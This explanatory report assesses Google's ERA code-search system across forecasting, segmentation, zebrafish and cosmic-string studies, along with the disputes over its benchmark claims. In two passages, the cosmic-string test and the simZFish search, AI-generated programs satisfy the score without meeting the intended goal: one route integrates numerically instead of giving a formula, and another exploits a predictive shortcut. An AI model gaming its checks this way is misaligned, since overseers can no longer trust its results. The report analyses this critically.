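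Suppose Google had scored 12 in a set of quiet weeks in which the ensemble scored 10. Google would have done 20% worse, but its average would still look far better than the ensemble's season average of 41. NFIDD therefore teaches students to use relative scores that compare models in pairs, which partly adjusts for how difficult the weeks each model forecast were. The 2025–26 COVID-19 ranking requires the same care because Google joined a hub that runs all year.

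The hub's data don't show whether ERA wrote the model behind those 12 early submissions, but the model's narrow intervals are a clue. Its 50% intervals contained the true count 43% of the time and its 90% intervals 85% of the time, compared with 56% and 91% for the ensemble. Interval width made up only 22% of Google's score, compared with 49% of the ensemble's. One referee had thought narrower intervals were the clearest advantage of ERA's retrospective forecasts. In these live weeks, Google's intervals were a little too narrow, which is a risk for hospitals that use the upper end of a forecast to decide how many beds to prepare.

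A second winter would show whether Google's lead lasts. The new flu season had begun by 13 November 2026, but Google was not among the 36 groups on the CDC's list for that week. Google may have started later than it did the previous year, but 2025–26 is so far the only flu season in which its live forecasts can be compared with the CDC's ensemble.

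## Time series, satellite images and zebrafish neurons

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as weekly hospital admissions. ERA's broadest forecasting test covered many other kinds, with intervals from seconds to years. The paper gives less space to this test and to the experiments on satellite images and zebrafish neurons than to gene data and COVID-19, and the published version puts the satellite and zebrafish experiments in the supplement. In Nature's review file, a referee complained that the results became "formulaic" after the first examples, with less depth in the later ones.

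### GIFT-Eval and its error score

Salesforce researchers built the time-series benchmark, *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), to test programs meant to forecast any series. It contains 28 datasets with over 144,000 series from seven domains. It divides them into 97 tasks, which differ in ways such as the recording interval and how far ahead to forecast.

The ERA team used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), where lower is better:

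MASE = average error of the forecast / average change from one season to the next in the past data

Suppose a shop's daily sales differ by an average of 20 from those of the same day a week earlier. A forecast that is off by 15 on average has a MASE of 15/20 = 0.75. With this scaling, forecast errors can be compared between a shop that sells 100 items a day and one that sells 100,000.

The leaderboard then divides the forecast's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season. If repeating last week's sales gives an average error of 25, its MASE is 1.25, and the first forecast gets 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. The overall score is the geometric mean over the 97 tasks, so having half the naive forecast's error on one task cancels having twice its error on another.

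### A separate search for each task

In the first experiment, ERA searched through 300 programs for each of 92 tasks, or 27,600 in total. The programs could use standard Python libraries for statistics and machine learning. Most of the winning programs used boosted decision trees, combined several models, or split the time series into parts such as trend and season.

The table shows part of the 18 May 2025 leaderboard, as Aygün and colleagues report it. A pretrained model has already learned from many other series and can forecast a new one without further training. A fine-tuned model also gets some training on the new data.

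| Entry | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ERA, separate programs | Code from 92 searches | 0.671 |
| TTM-R2 | Fine-tuned | 0.679 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | Pretrained | 0.680 |
| TabPFN-TS | Pretrained | 0.692 |
| Chronos Bolt, base | Pretrained | 0.725 |
| ERA, one program | Code from basic libraries | 0.734 |
| Chronos Bolt, small | Pretrained | 0.738 |
| PatchTST | Neural network | 0.762 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Statistical | 0.964 |
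| Seasonal naive | Statistical | 1.000 |

ERA's separate programs came first, but only 1.2% ahead of TTM-R2. They probably did better than that lead suggests, because the team skipped the five largest tasks to save computing and gave ERA the naive baseline's score on them. If that score was 1.0 on each, ERA's average on the other 92 tasks was about 0.657. If ERA had only matched TTM-R2's average of 0.679 on the missing five, its overall score would have been about 0.658 and its lead would have been about 3%.

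The comparison is fair in one important way, since ERA's searches used the validation data and the team calculated the final scores on held-out test data. But the effort was unequal, because ERA wrote hundreds of programs for each task, whereas TimesFM 2.0 is a single pretrained model that handles every task without any fitting. Someone with one important series to forecast might find the extra work worthwhile, but someone with thousands of series would probably prefer TimesFM.

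### One program for every task

In the second experiment, ERA had to write a single forecasting program for all 97 tasks, using only basic libraries for arithmetic, tables and holiday dates. The program first fills in missing values and sometimes takes logarithms, which helps with series that grow exponentially. It then forecasts one component at a time, fitting each to whatever the earlier ones left unexplained.

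Suppose a museum wants to know how many visitors to expect next Monday, a week from now, which is a public holiday. With made-up numbers, the steps could look like this:

| Step | How the program estimates it | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Median of recent days | 400 |
| Trend | A line through the past data, flattened for later dates | +10 |
| Season | Average difference between Mondays and other days | −120 |
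| Holidays | Median effect of past holidays | +90 |
| Residual | Median of the latest errors, fading with time | +10 |
| Forecast | Sum | 390 |

The flattening matters because a straight line that fits the past month can give absurd forecasts a year ahead. The residual step corrects for recent bias. If recent forecasts have been 20 visitors too low, the program adds nearly 20 to tomorrow's forecast and less to each later day's.

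The program comes with eight preset configurations, which switch components on or off and change their settings. It tries all eight on a task's validation data and uses the best one for the test. One preset is a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season, so the program can fall back on that when the other presets do worse.

The program scored 0.734, better than 26 of the 30 outside entries, including all the purely statistical ones. That is impressive for a program without a neural network. A scientist can also easily see why it made a particular forecast.

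People helped with the search, though. The first version scored 0.82. The team then allowed ten configurations and advised ERA to use the holiday library, and the score improved to 0.77. A final search of 500 programs cut the configurations to eight and reached 0.734. Because the team made the two changes in the middle step together, we can't tell how much the advice about holidays contributed. Aygün and colleagues also don't say whether 0.82 and 0.77 are validation or test scores. If they are test scores, the team had seen test results before deciding what to try next, but with so few decisions this could have helped only a little.

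### The dispute over "state of the art"

The preprint's abstract claimed state-of-the-art software for time-series forecasting. Referee 1 called the claim false because the leaderboard snapshot was older than several strong entries, including TiRex, Toto and TimeCopilot. TiRex and Toto both came out later in May 2025, more than three months before the ERA preprint. The referee found TimeCopilot especially relevant because it is also built around an AI agent.

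The referee also wanted a score for probabilistic forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It measures the accuracy of both a forecast's central value and its uncertainty, and is closely related to the WIS used for COVID-19.

In their first reply, the authors defended the snapshot as the most rigorous choice. The benchmark's organisers had corrected the data and scoring on 24 July 2025, after the experiments ended. In August they changed the rules to deal with leakage, because some pretrained models had seen test data during training. The authors therefore decided not to submit to the live leaderboard. They also didn't want to repeat the search with a newer Gemini model, which might have learned from published solutions to the benchmark.

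These are good reasons not to mix scores from before and after the changes, but they don't justify a claim to the state of the art, which is about the best methods available when the paper comes out. According to the preprint, about four new entries arrived each month, so nearly 50 could have been added in the year between the snapshot and publication. The authors could also have run their finished programs on the corrected data without a new search.

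On probabilistic scores, the authors answered that MASE had been the leaderboard's main ranking metric at the time, and that ranking by CRPS gives nearly the same order. The benchmark's GitHub page, *GIFT-Eval*, casts some doubt on the claim about MASE. Its log for 5 August 2025 records a new column ranking models by MASE, in line with the scheme used for the CRPS ranking, which suggests that the CRPS ranking came first. The two metrics may well give similar rankings for the models on the leaderboard, but that can't show how good ERA's uncertainty estimates would be, because these programs don't produce any.

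Referee 1 was not satisfied, and in the second round called the claim "highly problematic" and listed it among the reasons for declining the paper. This time the authors agreed. They removed time series from the abstract's list of state-of-the-art results and described that work as "a novel rule-based construction for time series forecasting". But they told the referee that the separate programs "might still be SOTA" (state of the art).

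They also proposed a sentence saying that the single program "remains one of the very few models on the leaderboard" that is not a foundation model (a large pretrained model). But they had never submitted it to the live leaderboard, and 12 of the 30 outside entries in the May snapshot were ordinary neural networks or statistical methods. It is unusual for a program of this kind to do so well, since PatchTST, the best of those 12, scored 0.762.

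ERA therefore has no rank on today's leaderboard, and its 0.671 isn't comparable with scores calculated after the July 2025 corrections. Other models have taken the lead since the snapshot. Salesforce's *Moirai 2.0* announced a model that ranked first by MASE among those without test-data leakage. The best Moirai model in the snapshot had scored 0.785. Although Salesforce also launched the leaderboard, the change at the top is a good reason to treat ERA's first place as a result from May 2025 only.

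### Labelling every pixel in a satellite image

The satellite-image task is semantic segmentation, giving every pixel a label such as building, tree or water. People use it to monitor land use and assess damage after disasters. It is difficult because the same place looks different across seasons and times of day, and buildings vary a lot in size and shape.

The dataset, DLRSD, has 17 kinds of label. The team used 80% of the images for training and 420 for testing, which implies about 2,100 in total. The score is the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), the average of a ratio calculated for each label. The ratio is the number of pixels that the program correctly gave that label, divided by the number that have the label in the program's answer, the true answer or both.

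Suppose 100 pixels show buildings, and a program labels 100 pixels as buildings, 80 of them correctly. The two sets share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the score for buildings is 80/120 = 0.67. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If 97% of the pixels were grass and 3% were water, a program that labelled everything as grass would be right on 97% of pixels but have an mIoU of only 0.485.

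ERA's three best programs scored 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The best of the five published methods that Aygün and colleagues list, RE-Net from 2021, scored 0.762.

All three programs use standard networks. Two use versions of U-Net, which compresses an image into a summary of its contents and then expands it back to full size to label the pixels. The compressing half, called the encoder, had already been trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The third and best program uses SegFormer, a newer type of network based on the transformer, the design behind most language models.

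The programs also label several flipped or rotated copies of each test image, then return the predictions to the original orientation and average them. This improves accuracy by reducing errors that depend on orientation, but it requires running the network four to eight times per image.

None of these techniques is new, and an experienced engineer might have combined them in much the same way. The team didn't report a simple baseline, such as a standard U-Net with a pretrained encoder and no search, so it is hard to say how much of the lead came from ERA.

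The published scores are also a weak standard. DLRSD had no shared leaderboard in this comparison, and the team took the other methods' scores from their papers instead of running those methods on its own 420 test images. The newer methods in the list all scored lower than the one from 2021, and the newest, a deliberately small network, scored 0.580. If researchers had been competing on the same test, we would expect the scores to rise over time.

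### Did the test images guide the search?

The paper is unclear about whether the 420 test images also guided ERA's search. Aygün and colleagues write that "for each experiment" they validated performance on these images, and the most natural reading is that the images also scored the programs during the search. They assured a referee that they had kept test results out of the search, but the example they gave was the gene data.

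However, the scores for one of the two U-Net programs suggest that the search used different images from the final test. The program's best score in the supplement's search tree is 0.815, but the results table gives it 0.80. The team could also have trained the network again and got a slightly worse result by chance.

Either way, luck in choosing the winner is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.04 to 0.06. A bigger problem is that the published methods were tested under different conditions. ERA clearly wrote good segmentation software, but the comparison doesn't establish that it was the best available. The abstract sent to Nature in April 2026 still called it state-of-the-art, although the evidence for that is weaker than it was for time series, where all the methods were scored on the same test.

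### Predicting the activity of a zebrafish brain

ZAPBench, the zebrafish benchmark, is based on a two-hour recording of neural activity in one larval fish, divided into 7,879 time steps of about 0.9 seconds each. ERA's programs received four steps (less than four seconds) and had to predict the next 32 (about half a minute). Each full forecast covers 71,721 neurons, so it contains about 2.3 million numbers.

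The benchmark's creators had already tested several methods. Most predict from the neurons' activity traces. The strongest method, a version of U-Net for video, works directly on the three-dimensional film of the brain. It can use the positions of the neurons and other spatial information missing from the traces, but it needs far more computation.

ERA's first program works on the traces and combines three kinds of information:

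- **Recent activity:** filters pick out patterns in each neuron's last four steps.
- **The whole brain:** the program learns a summary of what all the neurons are doing, which it calls a "global brain state".
- **The individual neuron:** a learned list of numbers describes how each neuron tends to behave.

A neural network processes all of this and predicts the 32 steps at once. The whole-brain summary probably matters, because earlier methods struggled to use other neurons' activity to improve their predictions.

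This program beat every other method, including the video model, at every distance except one step ahead. The team then ran a second search just for that case, and the resulting program took first place there. Like the first program, it summarises the whole brain, but it weights each neuron according to the current activity and uses the summary to adjust how it processes the others. ERA therefore needed two programs to lead at every distance, while the video model is a single method.

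Both programs train in less than two hours on one T4, a fairly modest graphics processor. The video model took 36 hours on 16 A100s, which are much faster chips, or 576 processor-hours. Finding the first program took about 2,480 hours on T4s, so the shorter training time mainly benefits people who train the finished program themselves, and it could make a big difference to a laboratory that wants to try many variations.

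This is the strongest of the three comparisons. All the methods used the same split of the data, and validation data, separate from the final test data, guided the search. The team trained each method three times and reported 95% confidence intervals. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann, the lead author of the benchmark's paper, also worked on the ERA experiment. His involvement makes mistakes in running the older methods less likely, but it also gave the ERA team an expert's knowledge of the task.

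The main limitation is that all the data come from one fish in one session. The confidence intervals cover only the variation between training runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary between fish. ERA's programs also learn about each neuron individually, and neurons don't match up one to one between fish, so the programs would need new training for another fish. The team tested only forecasts made from four time steps of history. The video model had been especially strong with so little history, which makes ERA's win more impressive, but we don't know whether ERA would also lead with more.

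### A model made of simulated neurons

A program can predict neurons' activity well without explaining how they work. So the team told ERA to build a third program with Jaxley, a library for simulating neurons in physical detail. This program simulates each neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, published in 1952, which describe how a neuron's voltage changes as charged particles flow through its membrane.

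This program was about as accurate as the older methods that use activity traces, but it didn't beat the video model. It is also less of a physical model than it sounds. It keeps changing each neuron's physical properties according to that neuron's recent activity, and it simulates the neurons with no connections between them. A neural network then corrects the predictions for the whole brain at once.

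Aygün and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise because nobody yet had a wiring diagram of this fish's brain. But they don't report how well the program predicts without the correction, so the neural network may account for much of the accuracy. With a wiring diagram, a program could simulate the actual connections. Lueckmann and two colleagues later tried this on a simulated fish.

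## Uses on open scientific questions, and access for other scientists

In Nature's review file, Referee 1 agreed that ERA improves software but doubted that this amounts to discovery. In this referee's view, solving a scientific problem means reasoning about theory, mechanisms or mathematics, which people can do with little data. Five of ERA's six tasks were predictive modelling, and only the one on integrals came close to scientific inference. The referee concluded that the benchmarks showed skill at engineering and optimisation.

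The authors accepted much of this. They had chosen problems on which they could compare ERA's results with people's, and most of these involved prediction or optimisation. But they argued that the method could do more, and cited two studies finished after they submitted the paper. One derived formulas for the gravitational waves from cosmic strings, and the other recovered a neural circuit in a simulated zebrafish. They also mentioned a third study, on how air traffic changes how much sunlight the Earth reflects. They said ERA had solved that problem very quickly, but they were still writing up the work in February 2026.

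Referee 1 replied that preprints without peer review weren't enough to support such broad claims. Aygün and colleagues then toned down the paper, but they still describe the two studies in an appendix called "Towards Genuine Discovery". Whether the studies address the referee's objection depends on how much of the work ERA did.

### A formula for cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical thread-like defects in spacetime that may have formed in the early universe. A closed loop of string would vibrate and give off gravitational waves at a basic frequency and its multiples, called harmonics. Physicists became more interested in these waves after astronomers timing pulsars (rapidly spinning stars) found a background of gravitational waves across the sky.

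For one family of loops, the power in harmonic N depends on an integral over all directions:

I(N, α) = ∫ f(e₁) · f(e₂) dΩ, with f(t) = [1 − (−1)^N cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

The angle α describes the shape of the loop, and e₁ and e₂ measure how closely a direction lines up with each of the two lines that define the loop. Where a direction lines up exactly with one of these lines, the numerator and denominator of f are both zero. The ratio stays finite, but a computer can't divide zero by zero. f also has tall, narrow peaks nearby, which make numerical integration unreliable.

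A physicist had already posed the problem in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had found a formula for a special case and calling the case of a general angle "the obvious next step". According to Google Research, the special case was a square loop, where α is 90 degrees.

In *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) combined ERA's tree search with Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini made for long reasoning. Each node contained a proposed formula and a Python function to calculate it. The test program ran the function at random values of N and α and compared the results with precise numerical integration, giving better scores for smaller differences.

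The search produced about 600 candidates, over 80% of which failed the test because of algebraic errors or numerical problems. After a failure, the system gave the model the error message and the size of the error.

A program could score well here by integrating numerically, which would match the answer without containing a formula. The prompt therefore included a request for an elegant closed form, and a later prompt ruled out numerical integration. Agreement at random points also isn't a proof, so somebody still had to check the derivations.

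### The six derivations

All six methods write f as a sum of simpler functions, but they choose different ones.

| Methods | f written as a sum of | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Powers of t | Accurate for small N, unstable for large N |
| 4 and 5 | Legendre polynomials | Stable and fast |
| 6 | Gegenbauer polynomials | Stable, with an exact formula for each coefficient |

The powers of t fail because of rounding. At N = 20, some terms in the series for the cosine are as large as 10²⁶, and they have to cancel to leave a number between −1 and 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the rounding errors can be ten billion times larger than the answer.

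Legendre polynomials are standard building blocks for functions on a sphere. They turn the integral into a single sum:

I(N, α) = 4π · Σ C₂ⱼ² · P₂ⱼ(cos α) / (4j + 1)

Here P₂ⱼ is a Legendre polynomial and C₂ⱼ is the amount of it in f. These coefficients are hard to find because f is divided by 1 − t². Gegenbauer polynomials help because the rule for extracting their coefficients multiplies f by 1 − t², which cancels the division. The first coefficient, C₀, is then a known special function, and each of the others follows from a finite sum.

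Aygün and colleagues call the result a "closed-form exact solution". This is true of each coefficient, but the power is still an infinite sum over the coefficients. A physicist may get more use from the approximation that Brenner and colleagues give for large N:

P_N ≈ 128Gμ² / (π²N² sin²α) · [γ + ln(πN sin α) + cos α · ln tan(α/2)]

G is the gravitational constant, μ is the string's mass per unit length, and γ is about 0.577. For a square loop, the bracket reduces to γ + ln(πN), which is 6.3 at N = 100 and 8.6 at N = 1,000. The thousandth harmonic therefore has about 1/73 of the power of the hundredth. The formula agrees closely with the exact series at N = 1,000, but at N = 10 the exact values still oscillate around it.

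### What people and the larger model contributed

The paper describes a good deal of human steering, although its abstract credits AI with solving the problem "autonomously". Once the search had found good methods, the team described them in the prompt and told the model not to use them. This led to the methods based on powers of t, the weakest of the six.

The search also left Method 6 unfinished, with each coefficient still an infinite sum. A researcher started a new session with a larger version of Deep Think, gave it the results so far, and asked it to check the proofs and look for simplifications. The larger model corrected an error in Method 5 that the numerical test had not caught. It then showed that Methods 5 and 6 were equivalent and used this to replace the infinite sums with finite ones. Brenner and colleagues describe this step as a "human-AI handoff rather than a fully autonomous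 pipeline".

The formula for large N also came from prompting the model directly. The team asked for an approximation, found that the leading term didn't match the numerical results well enough, and asked for the next term. That gave an infinite series. They asked whether the model could sum it, and it did, using a technique from quantum field theory.

This study answers part of the referee's objection, because it produced new mathematics without any data to fit. It is weaker evidence for ERA in particular, because Brenner and colleagues don't report how well Deep Think does on this problem without tree search, and the two most polished results came after the search had ended.

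The problem's importance is also debatable. The same three authors called the integral "a roadblock in theoretical astrophysics" in the cosmic string section of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), but a month later they wrote that they were not claiming deep significance for it.

### A simulated zebrafish with a known circuit

Nobody fully knows the mechanism in a real brain, so it is very hard to check whether a program has found it. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, avoided this problem with simZFish, a simulation of a larval zebrafish that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. Because people wrote its neural circuit, the researchers could compare ERA's programs with the true mechanism.

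The part of the circuit the team studied has 36 units. Eight early units respond to motion seen by the eyes, 24 middle units combine the signals from both eyes, and four command units control swimming and turning. The team recorded the units' activity every millisecond while the fish saw four patterns of moving stripes. They used three patterns for training, validation and an ordinary test, and kept the fourth for a harder test on a pattern absent from training.

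Each program received the units' latest activity, the visual input and a signal showing whether the fish was swimming. It predicted the next millisecond of activity, then used that prediction to make the next one, for 256 steps. ERA scored programs by their average error on validation data from the three familiar patterns.

The team used Gemini 3 Flash to run two searches of up to 500 programs each. The prompt for the second search included the circuit's wiring. The table compares the best program from each search, with activity measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

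| Error of the best program | Without wiring | With wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predictions, new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Influence of units on one another | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The third row measures how closely the program matches the true circuit when a small change in one unit affects the others. Without the wiring, ERA's program predicted familiar patterns almost perfectly and easily beat standard forecasting methods. On the new pattern, its error was nearly 3,000 times larger.

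### Why the unconstrained search found shortcuts

Suppose early unit A drives a middle unit and early unit B doesn't, but A and B are always active together in the training patterns. A program that predicts the middle unit from B will then get the same score as one that predicts it from A. If a new pattern activates only B, the program that uses B will be wrong. More data from the old patterns wouldn't help, because A and B would still be active together.

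The shortcut in ERA's program was to predict the middle units' activity from their own previous values. In the true circuit, their activity depends only on the current activity of the early units. But the early units change slowly, by at most 1% of the remaining gap per millisecond, so the middle units' last values predict their next ones very well. ERA's program relied on links among the middle units and mostly missed the links from the early units.

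According to the prompt, the test would include unseen patterns, and the model should "capture the underlying causal rules, not memorize training sequences". But the score included only familiar patterns, so ERA could not favour programs that followed this instruction.

The search picked an unusually bad program by this measure. The 50 highest-scoring programs from the search without wiring had a median error of about 0.008 on the new pattern, and the winning program's error was 17 times larger. If the team had scored the finished programs on a second new pattern, it could probably have picked a much better one without changing the search.

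The wiring described in the second prompt ruled out the shortcut, because the middle units depended only on the early units and not on their own past. The prompt also included a table of which of the 192 possible links from early to middle units existed. The table didn't give any link's strength or sign (whether the link excited or inhibited its target), so the program had to learn these from the data. The best program got both the signs and the relative strengths right.

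But the prompt contained more information than a map of a real brain would. It matched each early unit to its visual input and specified which groups of units have memory of their past. The simulated recordings also had no measurement noise and included every relevant unit. Lueckmann and colleagues leave noisy and incomplete recordings to future work. They expect the wiring diagram of the fish in ZAPBench, the benchmark of real zebrafish activity, to allow a more realistic test.

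In one control experiment, the researchers hid the visual input from the true circuit. Its forecasts were then worse than simply repeating the last value, because the circuit's activity fades without input. Programs for ZAPBench usually get only past activity as input, so the correct mechanism could lose to a wrong one. Ranking first on the benchmark is therefore good evidence that ERA's programs predict accurately, but weak evidence that they capture the correct mechanism.

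The study therefore supports both sides of the dispute. ERA recovered a mechanism, as the authors told the referee it could, but only after people had supplied much of the mechanism's structure. The referee was also right to distinguish prediction from discovery, because the best predictor on familiar data had the wrong mechanism. ERA discovered nothing new about zebrafish, since people had written the circuit.

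### Carbon dioxide, retail sales, solar panels and runoff

According to Dorfman and Brenner, eight manuscripts had applied ERA to specific problems by May 2026. The live respiratory forecasts have the strongest outside evidence. Google's announcements present thinner evidence for the other four applied studies.

| Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide maps | Satellite data from other years and ground stations | Captures real variation, with an estimate every 10 minutes |
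| Retail sales | A commercial consensus forecast and one from the Chicago Fed | As good or better |
| Solar panel shapes | No baseline named | A fan of 500 triangles |
| River runoff | No baseline named | No result given |

The carbon dioxide study is the most developed. NASA's OCO-2 satellite measures the gas precisely, but only along narrow tracks that it revisits every 16 days. The weather satellite GOES-East scans a whole hemisphere every 10 minutes but was not designed to detect carbon dioxide. ERA wrote a neural network that estimates carbon dioxide levels from GOES-East's 16 wavelength bands, weather data, the angle of the sun and the day of the year. The researchers trained the network on measurements from OCO-2 and a related instrument, OCO-3.

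Google Research reports that the estimates agree with OCO-2 data from other years and with a separate network of ground stations. Both comparisons test the estimates on new data, and the ground stations are especially useful because they don't share the satellite's errors. The announcements don't give how large the estimates' errors are, so we can't tell how small a change in carbon dioxide the maps can detect.

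The network could also have learned shortcuts of its own. Carbon dioxide follows a regular seasonal cycle, so the day of the year alone would predict some of the variation in another year. The satellite bands also show what the ground looks like, so the network might learn to predict more carbon dioxide wherever the ground looks like a city. Google's map of Los Angeles shows higher levels over the city, but this shortcut could produce the same picture. A stronger test would be to check whether the estimates change when a city's emissions do.

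The retail model uses US economic indicators, Google Trends data, past patterns and consumer sentiment. Dorfman and Brenner report that it matched or beat both competing forecasts, but they don't say by how much, over what period, or whether the team made its forecasts in advance. The last point matters because the government revises retail figures after first publishing them, so a test on past months can have the same hindsight problem as ERA's retrospective COVID-19 forecasts.

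For the solar study, the team combined ERA with Antigravity, Google's software for coding with AI agents, to find panel shapes that capture more energy. The best design was a fan of triangles that traps scattered sunlight without shading itself from behind. Dorfman and Brenner call it a potential design for a future device, so the result appears to come from calculation alone. A physical panel with 500 faces would also have to be affordable to build.

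The announcement mentions runoff only in its acknowledgements, which credit the paper to Ignacio Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Tapio Schneider. The announcements give evidence of testing on new data only for the carbon dioxide maps, and that evidence comes from Google itself.

### Computational Discovery

Scientists outside Google can apply to use Computational Discovery, an experimental tool built from ERA and AlphaEvolve. Kohli and Matias present it as a way for researchers to test more hypotheses by computer than they can now. Quartz (2026) reports that the tool generates and scores thousands of versions of a program in parallel, for subjects such as solar forecasting and epidemiology.

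Computational Discovery is one of three prototypes that Google announced together. Hypothesis Generation, built with AI co-scientist, proposes and debates research ideas, and Literature Insights helps scientists search published studies. In principle, a scientist could take an idea from either of these and test it with Computational Discovery. ERA had weak results with ideas from AI co-scientist, so the scientist would have reason to check carefully that the code still follows the idea.

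In May 2026, Google opened Computational Discovery to "trusted testers" and said it would widen access gradually. Individual researchers register their interest through Google Labs, while large organisations go through Google Cloud. In October, Google offered 200 European scientists access to its frontier models and scientific tools, according to Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026). The article's summary mentions AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but not Computational Discovery, so the offer may not include it.

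Scientists who don't want to wait can run the released search code instead. The eight manuscripts are weak evidence of how easy this will be, because Google scientists and their collaborators wrote them. Those teams could ask ERA's developers for help, and several teams included some of the developers.

### Less expertise needed, including for harm

Easier access also carries risks. Referee 5 wrote that scientific discovery "can be dangerous if not performed with care". The authors agreed that there was a safety risk and added a passage warning that ERA "significantly lowers the technical expertise required" for sophisticated computational work, which makes it easier to use advanced models in sensitive or potentially dangerous fields. They described this as a general risk of combining better models with large amounts of computing.

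The warning mentions no particular field and includes no proposed safeguards. Google praises ERA in both of its announcements for "democratizing" expert modelling, which is also what the warning is about. The same program can sometimes be used for both good and harm. A model that predicts whether a chemical is toxic helps a drug company avoid harmful compounds, but someone else could use it to look for them.

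ERA can only improve what a computer can test and score, so it can't replace laboratory work or supply materials, which limits the danger somewhat. But where good data or simulations already exist, it could save a malicious user much of the programming, and the user wouldn't need to understand the finished code to run it.

Google can choose who uses Computational Discovery and can refuse dangerous requests. It has less control over the released search code, which works with any language model a user connects. For those users, the main safeguards are those built into the model they choose.
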